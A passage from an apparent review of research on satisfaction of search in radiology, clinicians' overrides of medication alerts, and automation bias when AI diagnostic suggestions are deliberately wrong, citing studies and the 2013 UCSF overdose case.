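In 1991, Berbaum and colleagues tested whether radiologists stop searching once they find an added nodule, which would shorten the time they spend on the X-ray. The radiologists missed more native abnormalities when the nodule was present, but the researchers found no difference in total time. In 1998, they tracked the readers' eyes and found that their gaze rested on the native abnormalities for equally long with and without the nodule. Many researchers concluded that early stopping was at most a minor cause of the misses.

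In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that total time is the wrong measure, because it includes the time spent examining and reporting the first abnormality. They cite a 2013 experiment in which Berbaum and colleagues added a nodule to CT scans, which radiologists view slice by slice. Readers then spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained the nodule and 12 seconds less on the others. The total hardly changed, even though readers spent less time searching for other abnormalities.

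Hollingworth and colleagues then ran their own experiment, published in August 2026. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and asked people to find every "ghost". Each scene contained no face, one face, or one obvious face and one faint one. As in Berbaum's design, each faint face appeared both alone and with an obvious one. The participants had an average of 30 seconds per scene.

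| | 60 laypeople | 18 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Found the faint face when it was alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Found the faint face when an obvious one was also there | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Average time before giving up, nothing found | 16.5 seconds | 31.9 seconds |
| Average time before giving up, only the obvious face found | 12.8 seconds | 21.2 seconds |

The radiologists' 21.2 seconds include the time they took to report the obvious face, so their search was even shorter. The effect remained in both groups after the correction for bias. Laypeople who searched longer after finding an obvious face also found more of the faint ones. This is the best evidence so far for the original explanation, though differences in search time accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the effect's strength between people.

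The participants also had some reason to stop. Only a third of the scenes with an obvious face contained a second one, whereas half the scenes without an obvious face contained a faint one. Nobody told the participants these proportions, but the practice scenes had a similar imbalance, and participants saw the right answers afterwards. A person who had found the obvious face therefore had less to gain by continuing than a person who had found nothing. Expectations seem to affect how long people search. In an experiment by Stothart and Brockmole that Adamo and colleagues describe, people who expected a second target searched longer after finding the first. In a clinic, one abnormality can be a reason to expect others, for instance after a serious fall.

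### Attention, memory and reluctance to report

Another explanation is that after finding one abnormality, the reader looks for more of the same kind. In a simulated baggage check with nearly 100 kinds of target, Biggs and colleagues found fewer misses when the two targets had the same colour or belonged to the same category, such as a gun and bullets. Misses were rarest when the targets were identical, but some remained, so this can't be the whole cause. If the same holds for X-rays, a reader who has just found three fractures is probably most at risk of missing something that looks nothing like a fracture.

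The first target may also take up working memory, the small store of things a person can keep in mind at once. Cain and Mitroff tested this by removing the first target from the screen as soon as people had found it, and people then missed the second less often. In other experiments, people were especially likely to miss a second target if they looked at it within about half a second of the first, or if it sat in a cluttered part of the display. Clutter did not have this effect when there was only one target.

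Adamo and colleagues combine these results in what they call the attentional template theory. They propose that the first target becomes the pattern the searcher holds in mind. Until that pattern fades, it uses up memory and biases the search towards similar targets. They acknowledge that the theory is largely untested.

Eye-tracking can show whether a reader ever looked at an abnormality they missed. In a 1995 study of chest X-rays, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. In the simpler displays of letters, people never looked at about half of the targets they missed. Adamo and colleagues suggest this is because radiologists know where abnormalities tend to occur, whereas the letters could be anywhere. The X-ray result is evidence against early stopping as a full explanation for missed abnormalities. Early stopping may still contribute, because a reader's eyes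 can pass over a faint shadow without recognising it, and a reader who stops early loses the chance of a second look.

Even a long look at an abnormality doesn't show whether the reader failed to recognise it or recognised it and dismissed it. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2000) therefore asked 20 readers to describe aloud what they were looking at and what they suspected as they read 58 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. In most of the remaining misses, the readers had not mentioned the abnormality as suspicious, so the problem was mainly recognition. But the added nodule no longer reduced the AUC when readers talked through their search, so the method had changed the effect it was meant to measure. Berbaum and colleagues think that speaking made the readers search more deliberately.

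A later replication suggested instead that a first finding affects the decision to report others. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) repeated the original design with digital images, using 64 X-rays and 20 radiologists. The added nodule made no detectable difference to accuracy (P = 0.93) or inspection time (P = 0.58), but it made the radiologists clearly more reluctant to report the other abnormalities. When the researchers reanalysed their experiments from the 1990s, they found the same reluctance, along with a loss of accuracy. They don't know why the loss of accuracy disappeared, but suggest that changes in training and practice may have played a part.

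The two results may be compatible. A reader with a higher threshold could dismiss a faint shadow so quickly that they never mention it, which a spoken account would record as a failure of recognition. An abnormality goes untreated whether the radiologist missed it or saw it and left it out of the report, but the choice of remedy depends on which happened. More searching time would help a reader who stops too early, but it would do little for one who sees the abnormality and decides that it isn't worth reporting.

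### When a prompt supplies the first finding

A prompt is a mark or message by which software draws a reviewer's attention to a finding. Prompts might weaken satisfaction of search, because a reader who gets help finding a nodule has more attention left for the rest of the image. Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*. Sixteen readers examined 57 chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half of the X-rays already showed other abnormalities. A white dot on the response sheet marked the position of every added nodule and nothing else, which made the prompts more accurate than those of any real product.

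The readers had to look at the marked spot and accept or reject the prompt, then describe any other abnormality and rate their confidence in it. This task resembles reviewing an AI list that contains one correct item and may have left something out.

The prompts did help with the nodules. Readers reported 49, against 43 in an earlier experiment without prompts. But the prompts didn't stop detection of the other abnormalities from getting worse when a nodule was present. The AUC for these was 0.68 without the nodule and 0.65 with it, a loss not significantly different from that in the earlier experiment. Readers also seemed to have a higher threshold for reporting abnormalities than in the earlier studies, though this narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.052). Berbaum and colleagues took it as a possible sign that readers had searched less for the other abnormalities.

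The measured effect is small, and the evidence for it is limited. A drop of 0.03 means that a reader would rank three more pairs of X-rays in every hundred the wrong way round. The one-tailed test looked only for a change in the expected direction, which makes statistical significance easier to reach. Prompts and nodules always appeared together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and the comparison with unprompted reading relies on a different study. With 16 readers, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from the prompts. It does show that the effect can occur even when a prompt is perfectly accurate.

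*Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest* (Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues, 2013) reported results more favourable to prompts. It reversed the roles, with subtle nodules as the abnormalities that might be missed and other diseases as the distraction. Fifteen trainee radiologists read 51 CT scans, and the researchers found no satisfaction of search. They suggest that the trainees found so few nodules to begin with that there was little room for a decline. When simulated prompts marked the nodules, the trainees' accuracy rose sharply for nodules and did not fall for the other abnormalities. The trainees also found nodules much better in a session without the other diseases. Someone checking for everything may therefore check less well for each thing, which is a problem for a reviewer looking for whatever is missing from a long list.

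Neither experiment included false alarms, which real software produces in large numbers. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) included them in *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* They tracked the eyes of 47 people without medical training who searched for a target in a noisy image. For some participants, simulated software marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors, which are harmless items that resemble a target. In the first of two experiments, the marks showed where a target might be. They improved performance overall, but people who had them missed unmarked targets more often than people who worked without marks. In the second, the marks helped people identify items rather than locate them, and the researchers found no benefit and no significant harm. In both experiments, people with marks examined a smaller part of the image.

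This differs from satisfaction of search because the marks can narrow the search before the person has found anything. A reviewer with a list could be affected by both, since the list directs attention to certain places and also supplies findings that may seem to explain the case. A later section covers cancers that readers miss when the AI gives no prompt.

The form of the mark matters too. Most prompts are binary, meaning the software marks everything above a fixed level of suspicion in the same way. In *Analog Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Information Can Be More Effective Than Binary Marks*, Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2016) compared binary marks with graded marks that showed how strong the software's evidence was at each spot. The participants were not experts, and the targets were artificial. They generally performed better with graded marks, whether targets were common or rare, probably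 because a binary mark doesn't show whether a finding barely passed the cut-off or passed it easily.

*The message matters*, a 2024 study of simulated breast screening, compared messages that a cancer was definitely present with messages that it was probably present. People missed fewer cancers when the message was definite and appeared only on images with a suspected cancer, so software should not necessarily sound unsure. Unlike a "probably" on every finding, a graded mark shows the reviewer which findings deserve the most attention. But the study also cites earlier work in which people searched more thoroughly after hearing that the software was less accurate, so a general warning may still be useful.

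### Checklists and thinking aloud

Tuddenham proposed that radiologists search systematically, for example from left to right. A checklist is the obvious way to make them do so, and it resembles an AI output that lists a result for every label, including the negative ones. Berbaum's *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (2006) tested a written checklist. With it, the nodule no longer had a detectable effect on how well readers found the other abnormalities. But overall accuracy was much lower than when readers had described their search aloud on the same X-rays, with an AUC of 0.68 compared with 0.75. The researchers advised against using the checklist. According to Pal's *A checklist* (2006), they thought it might have disrupted each reader's own way of searching.

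The readers also had to look away from the image to use the list. In *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016) removed this difficulty by having 20 radiologists speak the checklist aloud while they looked at 64 X-rays. The added nodule still made them much more reluctant to report other abnormalities, a result similar to that of the 2015 experiment without a checklist. The checklist evidently showed them where to look but didn't change how sure they wanted to be before reporting something.

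Free description worked better than either checklist, perhaps because it let readers search in their own order. This comparison is across separate experiments, and the free-description study used an older kind of image than the spoken checklist study, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Talking through every image would also be difficult in a busy department. Still, the results are a reason for caution about software that makes a reviewer tick off 124 labels in a fixed order, which could feel thorough but leave the reviewer less accurate than searching in their own order.

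### From one nodule to thirty findings

Most of these experiments add a single abnormality, so their results apply most directly to a reviewer who has accepted one correct finding and has to decide whether the image contains anything else. That reviewer may stop sooner or become more reluctant to report, and a correct prompt does not reliably prevent this. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, a 2026 paper on AI in breast imaging, gives the example of a radiologist who confirms the tumour that the AI has marked in one breast and misses suspicious calcium deposits in the other. The example is not data, but it is consistent with the 2007 experiment.

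The experiments tested the effect of only one earlier finding, so they don't show what happens as the list gets longer. In the forest scenes, one obvious face reduced detection of the faint face by roughly a sixth, from 58% to about 48%. If each of 30 findings reduced detection by the same proportion, the chance of noticing something else would fall to about 0.2%, which is implausible. If only the first finding mattered, the chance would stay at about 48% however long the list became. It could even rise with more findings, because a reviewer who sees many may conclude that the patient is very ill and look harder.

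These experiments also provide little evidence about how reviewers handle wrong findings on a list. Readers in the standard design look for abnormalities that nobody has pointed out, whereas a reviewer of an AI list also has to reject wrong findings already on it. A higher threshold for accepting findings might help with this, because the reviewer would reject more false alarms, but they would also reject more correct findings.

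Recent studies of AI come close to these questions but don't answer them. *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, a 2025 study of two radiologists, counted how many of their missed aneurysms were in patients with more than one. For the junior radiologist, the share was six out of ten without AI and two out of eight with it. For the senior one, it was three out of six without AI and four out of six with it. The numbers are tiny, and the share was lower with AI for the junior radiologist but higher for the senior one. The study also didn't compare the same aneurysm with and without a second one nearby.

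An eye-tracking study of AI marks on chest X-rays is also too small to settle the matter. An early version, *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), reports that only three readers took part and that the main analysis covered only cases in which the mark was correct. The version published in January 2026, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, notes that few studies have measured how such marks change a radiologist's search.

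*Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, the July 2026 comparison on 500 X-rays, used long lists. The software reported 730 findings and a senior radiologist 600. Two young radiologists reported 406 and 452 alone, and 449 and 502 after seeing the software's findings. That was still 151 and 98 fewer than the senior radiologist, although the software had detected nearly all the real abnormalities. Listing a correct finding evidently doesn't ensure that a radiologist will report it. The young radiologists may have distrusted the software or set a high threshold for reporting, and the study can't separate these causes because it didn't vary the length of the list.

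None of these studies kept the X-ray the same and changed only the list of findings, as an experiment would have to do to settle the question. Researchers could take X-rays with six known abnormalities and always leave the same one off the list, while the software reports none, one or all five of the others. If reviewers noticed the missing abnormality less often as the list grew, the list would be the cause, since the image had not changed. Another version could hide each finding once the reviewer had accepted it, as Cain and Mitroff did with their first target, to see whether a clear screen helps.

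An experiment with thirty findings per list would need different material, because the 124-finding model never returned more than 20 on one X-ray in its field study. It would also need more readers than the 15 to 20 in the radiology experiments described here. From a pilot study, Hollingworth and colleagues calculated that 40 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a single extra face. Comparing several list lengths could require more than 40 if the differences between them were smaller than that effect.

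## Medication alerts that doctors override

Long before AI read X-rays, prescribing software was giving doctors more alerts than they could study, and hospitals have recorded how doctors responded to millions of them. Each alert is a finding, such as "this patient is allergic to this drug". The doctor reviews it and can either change the order or override the alert, which means dismissing it and keeping the order.

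### How one order sets off several alerts

When a doctor enters an order, the software checks it against a set of rules and the patient's record. An interaction check pairs the new drug with each drug the patient already takes. An allergy check compares the drug with the patient's recorded allergies, a dose check compares the dose with the permitted range, and a duplicate check looks for other orders for the same or a similar drug. If a patient takes eight drugs, the software checks eight pairs for one new order, and the same order can also fail the allergy and dose checks.

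Many rules cover whole groups of drugs, which multiplies the alerts. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, describe the allergy alerts at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital. The software calls a match "definite" if the patient's record lists an allergy to the ordered drug, "probable" if it lists an allergy to another drug of the same class, such as morphine when the order is for codeine, and "possible" if the two drugs belong to different classes but might cause similar reactions. In 2023 the hospital had 101,492 allergy alerts for 9,111 patients, or about 11 per patient, and only 9.7% of the alerts were definite matches.

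*Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts in an Ambulatory Pharmacy* (Zhao, Schneider and Decker, 2026) examined 93,010 alerts that pharmacists had overridden. The median was two alerts per prescription filled, but the maximum was 89.

### How often doctors override

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug-drug interaction alerts. They estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

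Some hospitals have higher override rates. Doctors in Alabama overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts. HarmoniMD, which sells hospital software, cites a 2025 analysis of 196,225 alerts at an academic medical centre, where clinicians overrode 93.5% of all alerts and 98.9% of allergy alerts. Both analyses may describe the same hospital, since the allergy figure and the year of the data match.

*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that doctors in one emergency department overrode 63.8% of 102,887 alerts. They overrode 57.1% for the most severely ill patients and 68.6% for the least ill, and senior doctors overrode fewer than trainees. These doctors evidently weren't dismissing every alert by reflex, though the differences are modest.

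### When overriding is correct

A high override rate may mean that most alerts are wrong. Suppose one order in 1,000 is dangerous and the alert has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 100,000 orders, the software flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,990 of the 99,900 safe ones. Therefore, 95 of the 10,085 alerts are right, a precision of 0.94%.

A doctor who judged all these alerts perfectly would override 99.06% of them, and a doctor who dismissed them all unread would override 100%. Like the acceptance rates discussed earlier, the override rate hardly distinguishes the two, although the second doctor would let through 95 dangerous orders that the first would stop. A lower rate isn't necessarily better, because doctors who overrode only half of the alerts would change or cancel at least 4,900 safe orders.

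Reading every alert also takes time. With about 106 alerts for each dangerous order, a doctor who spends ten seconds per alert reads for about 18 minutes to find one such order. That may be worthwhile if the order could cause a fatal overdose, but probably not if it could cause only mild nausea.

The example is roughly in line with practice. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) counted 39,286 alerts on 374,133 orders in another emergency department, or 10.5%, compared with 10.1% in the example. The researchers examined 382 alerts in detail and judged 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. This is well above 0.94%, but it isn't an estimate for all alerts, because they chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode and then deliberately included nearly as many accepted alerts as overridden ones.

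Few medication alerts prevent harm. Pharmaceutical Press' *What is alert fatigue in healthcare?* (2026), an overview from a publisher that sells medicines information, cites an American analysis of 279,476 prescriptions that triggered alerts. The alerts probably prevented 402 adverse drug events, or about one for every 695 of these prescriptions. Of those events, 49 were potentially serious, or about one for every 5,700 prescriptions.

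### Judging the overrides one by one

Some researchers have checked patients' records to judge whether each override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, depending heavily on the type of alert. The table shows some results from one of these studies, in which Karen Nanji and colleagues examined outpatient prescriptions from 2009 to 2011.

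| Reason for the alert | Alerts that doctors overrode | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |
| Drug not on the preferred list | 85.0% | 57% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Interaction with another drug | 60.2% | 12% |
| Patient's kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate. But judging from the figures, they wrongly dismissed about 6% of all allergy alerts and 69% of all kidney alerts. One plausible reason is that a kidney alert is triggered by a recent test result, whereas an allergy alert is often triggered by an old entry about a related drug. The assumption that one order in 1,000 is dangerous clearly doesn't fit kidney alerts, though it may fit allergy alerts.

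In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho and colleagues also judged most overrides of kidney alerts inappropriate (only 85 of 289, or 29.4%, were appropriate). Prescribers who had received more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the others averaged 70%. The appropriate share was even lower in hospital wards, where Nanji's team judged only 2.2% of kidney alert overrides appropriate, compared with about 60% of all overrides, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden*.

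Whether an override is judged appropriate depends on the criteria. For interaction alerts, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely (kappa was 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the range probably comes from differences in criteria, alerts and patients rather than careless reviewing.

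The reasons doctors enter for overrides are not much help either. "Will monitor" is among the most common, but it doesn't show that anyone monitored the patient. Physicians in Alabama told Masud and colleagues informally that they often know when a false alarm is coming and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. Still, whether an override is appropriate seems to matter for patients. Masud and colleagues cite an intensive care study in which inappropriate overrides were associated with a sixfold increase in the risk of an adverse drug event.

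The benefit to patients when doctors do respond to an alert is less clear. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, combined eight studies, seven of them randomised trials, with 43,413 patients in total. Interaction alerts roughly doubled the odds that clinicians prescribed as the alert advised, but did not significantly reduce the interactions they were meant to prevent (odds ratio 0.86, confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). That interval is consistent with either a substantial benefit or some harm.

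### Overload or repetition

Researchers often blame alert fatigue when doctors dismiss alerts they should have heeded, but the term covers two explanations. One is overload, in which doctors receive more information than they have time or attention to sort, and miss the useful alerts among the useless ones. The other is desensitisation, in which doctors respond less each time they see the same alert. Hospitals should remove uninformative alerts or reduce doctors' workload if the cause is overload, and could retire old alerts or change how they look if it is desensitisation.

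*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. The records included about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. If overload explains the overrides, clinicians with more patients, sicker patients or more alerts per visit should accept a smaller share of alerts. If desensitisation explains them, the acceptance rate for a new alert should start high and then fall.

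The results mostly supported the overload explanation. A clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of them, while the others accepted 26.7%. The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference, so the problem seemed to be the complexity of each visit rather than the total amount of work.

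If each additional reminder reduces the acceptance rate by 30%, sending more can lead clinicians to act on fewer. The number accepted per visit would be proportional to n × 0.7ⁿ, where n is the number of reminders. This peaks at about three reminders, and clinicians would accept about as many in total with six as with one. However, Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and did not add reminders to anyone's screen, so their result doesn't prove that the extra reminders caused the 30% drop.

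One result also went against the overload explanation. Clinicians accepted reminders at nearly twice the rate for each additional drug alert they received per visit. Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured difference between patients, such as the number of drugs they take, explains this.

The test of desensitisation was weaker. Only six new reminders had run long enough and reached enough clinicians to be tested. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one of them, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But a typical clinician was receiving over 4,000 reminders a year and may have stopped paying attention to them before the six new ones arrived.

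Either overload or familiarity could explain the effect of repeated reminders. Ancker and colleagues count it as overload because a repeat seldom tells the clinician anything new. When clinicians overrode a drug alert the first time, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. But they accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts overall, so acceptance had little room to fall further.

Ancker and colleagues cite other studies with mixed results. Responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, as expected from desensitisation. For alerts about interactions with the blood thinner warfarin, the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. The warfarin result is the most relevant to long AI outputs because it suggests that trivial findings can make reviewers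 dismiss a serious one beside them.

### Measuring alert fatigue

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked for a measure of alert fatigue in 22 systematic reviews. Only one review stated a criterion for deciding whether fatigue is present, and it used the number of alerts. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) describes an override as "not a direct synonym for fatigue".

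Ray and colleagues illustrate the difference with Nanji's outpatient study. If doctors were generally tired of alerts, they would override every type at a similar rate, and the most relevant type would have the most inappropriate overrides. But the rates in the study differed greatly, and interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the most overrides. Doctors may therefore have underestimated interactions in particular, and stating the danger more clearly might help more than reducing the number of alerts, which could remove valid warnings.

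Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a statistically significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. They call the idea hypothetical and say it needs testing. The measure's advantage over the override rate is that a doctor who correctly dismisses false alarms doesn't count as fatigued.

The rate of appropriate responses could stay high even if a doctor stopped paying attention to alerts. In the earlier example, a doctor who judges every alert correctly has a rate of 100%. If that doctor stops reading the alerts and dismisses them all, the rate falls only to 99.06%. The rate for valid alerts alone would fall from 100% to zero, but experts would have to examine about 106 alerts to find each valid one. A baseline is also hard to establish in a hospital where the alerts have been running for years.

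Asking doctors how tired they feel wouldn't solve the problem, because people who have given up on alerts altogether may report less fatigue than those who still try to read them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, one participant said there was "no fatigue involved" because staff didn't rely on the alerts in their record system.

### The 2013 overdose in San Francisco

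In July 2013, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) admitted Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease, for a routine colonoscopy. According to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016), he was supposed to take one tablet of the antibiotic Septra that evening, but the hospital gave him about 39. Robert Wachter, UCSF's chief of hospital medicine, later wrote a book centered on the case, and he discusses the book in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows* (2015).

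EyeWorld explains that the error occurred because the order went through in milligrams per kilogram, the default for children. The software multiplied the intended total dose by the boy's weight, which produced an order for 38½ tablets. According to Wachter, the software warned both the doctor and the pharmacist about the dose, and both dismissed the warning. MetaFilter's *The Overdose* (2015) summarises his explanation that doctors and pharmacists learn to ignore alerts because there are so many.

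After that, nothing in the process tested whether the order made sense. A robot counted out the tablets. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) suggests that a human pharmacist would probably have questioned the order while counting out so many. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), the nurse, Brooke Levitt, did find the dose strange. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and scanned the barcode instead. The scan confirmed 39 tablets because it only checked that they matched the order. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme and gave him the tablets. He had a grand mal seizure but survived.

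One case can't show how much the number of alerts contributed, since the default unit, the barcode and the busy ward all played a part. But it does show that an average override rate can hide large differences between alerts. A dose nearly 39 times too high is much stronger evidence of a mistake than one slightly above the limit, and the software could have calculated the difference. A doctor who has seen hundreds of trivial dose warnings may correctly conclude that those warnings don't matter, but that conclusion doesn't apply to this one.

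### Ranking alerts by severity and changing who receives them

Tiered alerts take different forms depending on the danger. The most serious might block the order, moderate ones interrupt it, and minor ones appear without requiring a response. A severity label alone may achieve little. In Alabama, doctors overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening allergic reactions and 98.9% of the others. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) recommends limiting interaction alerts to severe risks. Pharmaceutical Press reports that hospitals have used tiered alerts successfully, but gives no figures.

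The strictest tier can also cause harm. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) reports a randomised trial of an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the San Francisco overdose. The combination can cause serious bleeding. The People's Pharmacy's *Safer Prescribing Still Elusive* reports that the trial included nearly 2,000 prescribers, who had to stop and check with a pharmacist. Some patients went without a crucial drug for up to three days. Someone therefore needs to be able to release a blocked order quickly, because a patient may need the drug even when the interaction warning is correct.

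When alerts go to pharmacists instead of doctors, the pharmacists face the same list. Zhao and colleagues studied 93,010 alerts that pharmacists had overridden, and a pharmacist also dismissed the warning in San Francisco. Acceptance does seem to depend on who receives the alert. In Ancker's study, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%. After adjustment for differences between their patients, nurse practitioners were still more than four times as likely to accept one. They may have been more careful or less confident in their knowledge of drugs, and the study did not establish whose decisions were better. A review by Hussain and colleagues, cited by Pharmaceutical Press, found that prescribers were more likely to accept alerts tailored to their field.

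### Removing alerts, and what goes missing

A few alert rules often cause many of the overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) traces nearly half of all overrides at one institution to eleven rules. One prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment because of an old diagnosis such as depression, even if the patient had come in for something else. Siwicki reports in *How NCH Healthcare reduced alert burden with more meaningful CDS* that staff at NCH Healthcare in Florida redesigned some alerts and reduced their weekly number by 16.6% to 37.5%.

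Removing irrelevant alerts gives reviewers less to read, and it can lower their override rate even if they check the remaining alerts no more carefully. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts, so the share they accepted doubled from 7% to 14%. The removal alone could produce that change. If pharmacists accept seven alerts in every 100 and the hospital removes 50 that they would have overridden, they now accept seven in 50, or 14%, without having changed a single decision.

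*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* measured prescribing after a hospital removed two kinds of alert, which together had appeared about 13,000 times a month. Prescriptions did not change significantly. This suggests that the removed alerts had little effect on prescribing, but also that physicians didn't respond noticeably better to the ones that remained. In the paper's survey, 81% of physicians reported alert fatigue and 55% admitted to dismissing alerts unread, yet 76% found alerts helpful.

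Hospitals also have reasons to keep alerts that nobody uses. Masud and colleagues mention the fear of legal liability if a patient is harmed after the hospital switches off an alert. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, based on interviews, found that administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations. Clinicians considered it successful if it changed treatment and helped patients, so an alert that doctors always dismiss can be a success to administrators but not to clinicians.

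Masud and colleagues propose a more selective way to remove allergy alerts. In 70% of the Alabama alerts, the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% the patient had received it after the allergy entered the record. They argue that software could suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts on the assumption that these patients tolerate the drug. That assumption may be wrong for some patients, because some reactions are delayed or never recorded, and drugs such as vancomycin can cause a reaction in someone who tolerated them before. If one in 1,000 of the 52,776 alerts in the 52% group were valid, the rule would hide about 53 useful warnings a year at this hospital.

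Machine learning could make such decisions using many more details of each patient and order. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes filters that learn how individual prescribers respond to alerts, and reports that they have been feasible at single hospitals. Masud and colleagues warn that models trained at one hospital may not work at another, and that models trained on doctors' responses can perpetuate poor decisions. For example, doctors overrode 78% of the kidney alerts in Nanji's study, but reviewers considered only 12% of those overrides appropriate. A filter that learned from those responses would hide most of the alerts.

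The studies of removing and filtering alerts provide little evidence of how many valid warnings are lost. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed patient outcomes. A hospital could have experts examine a random sample of the alerts it suppresses, but the sample would have to be large. At the precision in the earlier example, about nine of every 1,000 alerts would be valid before filtering, and 1,000 alerts suppressed by a good filter would include even fewer valid ones.

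## Experiments in which the AI's suggestion is deliberately wrong

Hospital records show how often doctors dismiss alerts, but experts have to review the charts to judge whether each dismissal was correct. Experimenters can avoid that review by using cases whose answers they already know. They show the reviewer a wrong finding, or leave out a real one, and count how often the reviewer notices.

### Two kinds of error, and reasonable trust

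*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) divides automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. In the X-ray example at the start, accepting the enlarged heart because the software reported it would be an error of commission, and overlooking the nodule because the software did not report it would be an error of omission.

However, a person can make the same mistake as the system without being biased. Suppose software answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90% of cases and a radiologist does so in 80%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the software is right 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or 69%, of the time. A radiologist with no other information should side with the software in every disagreement. This cuts the radiologist's error rate from 20% to 10%, but it also makes the radiologist wrong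 every time the software is wrong. A radiologist who sensibly followed this rule would score zero in an experiment that counted only the cases the software got wrong.

Evidence of bias therefore requires more than agreement with a wrong answer. The best experiments also record what the same people decide without the software, to identify the cases they get right on their own but wrong with it. People can also give good advice too little weight, which economists call automation neglect.

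### Following a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

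| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

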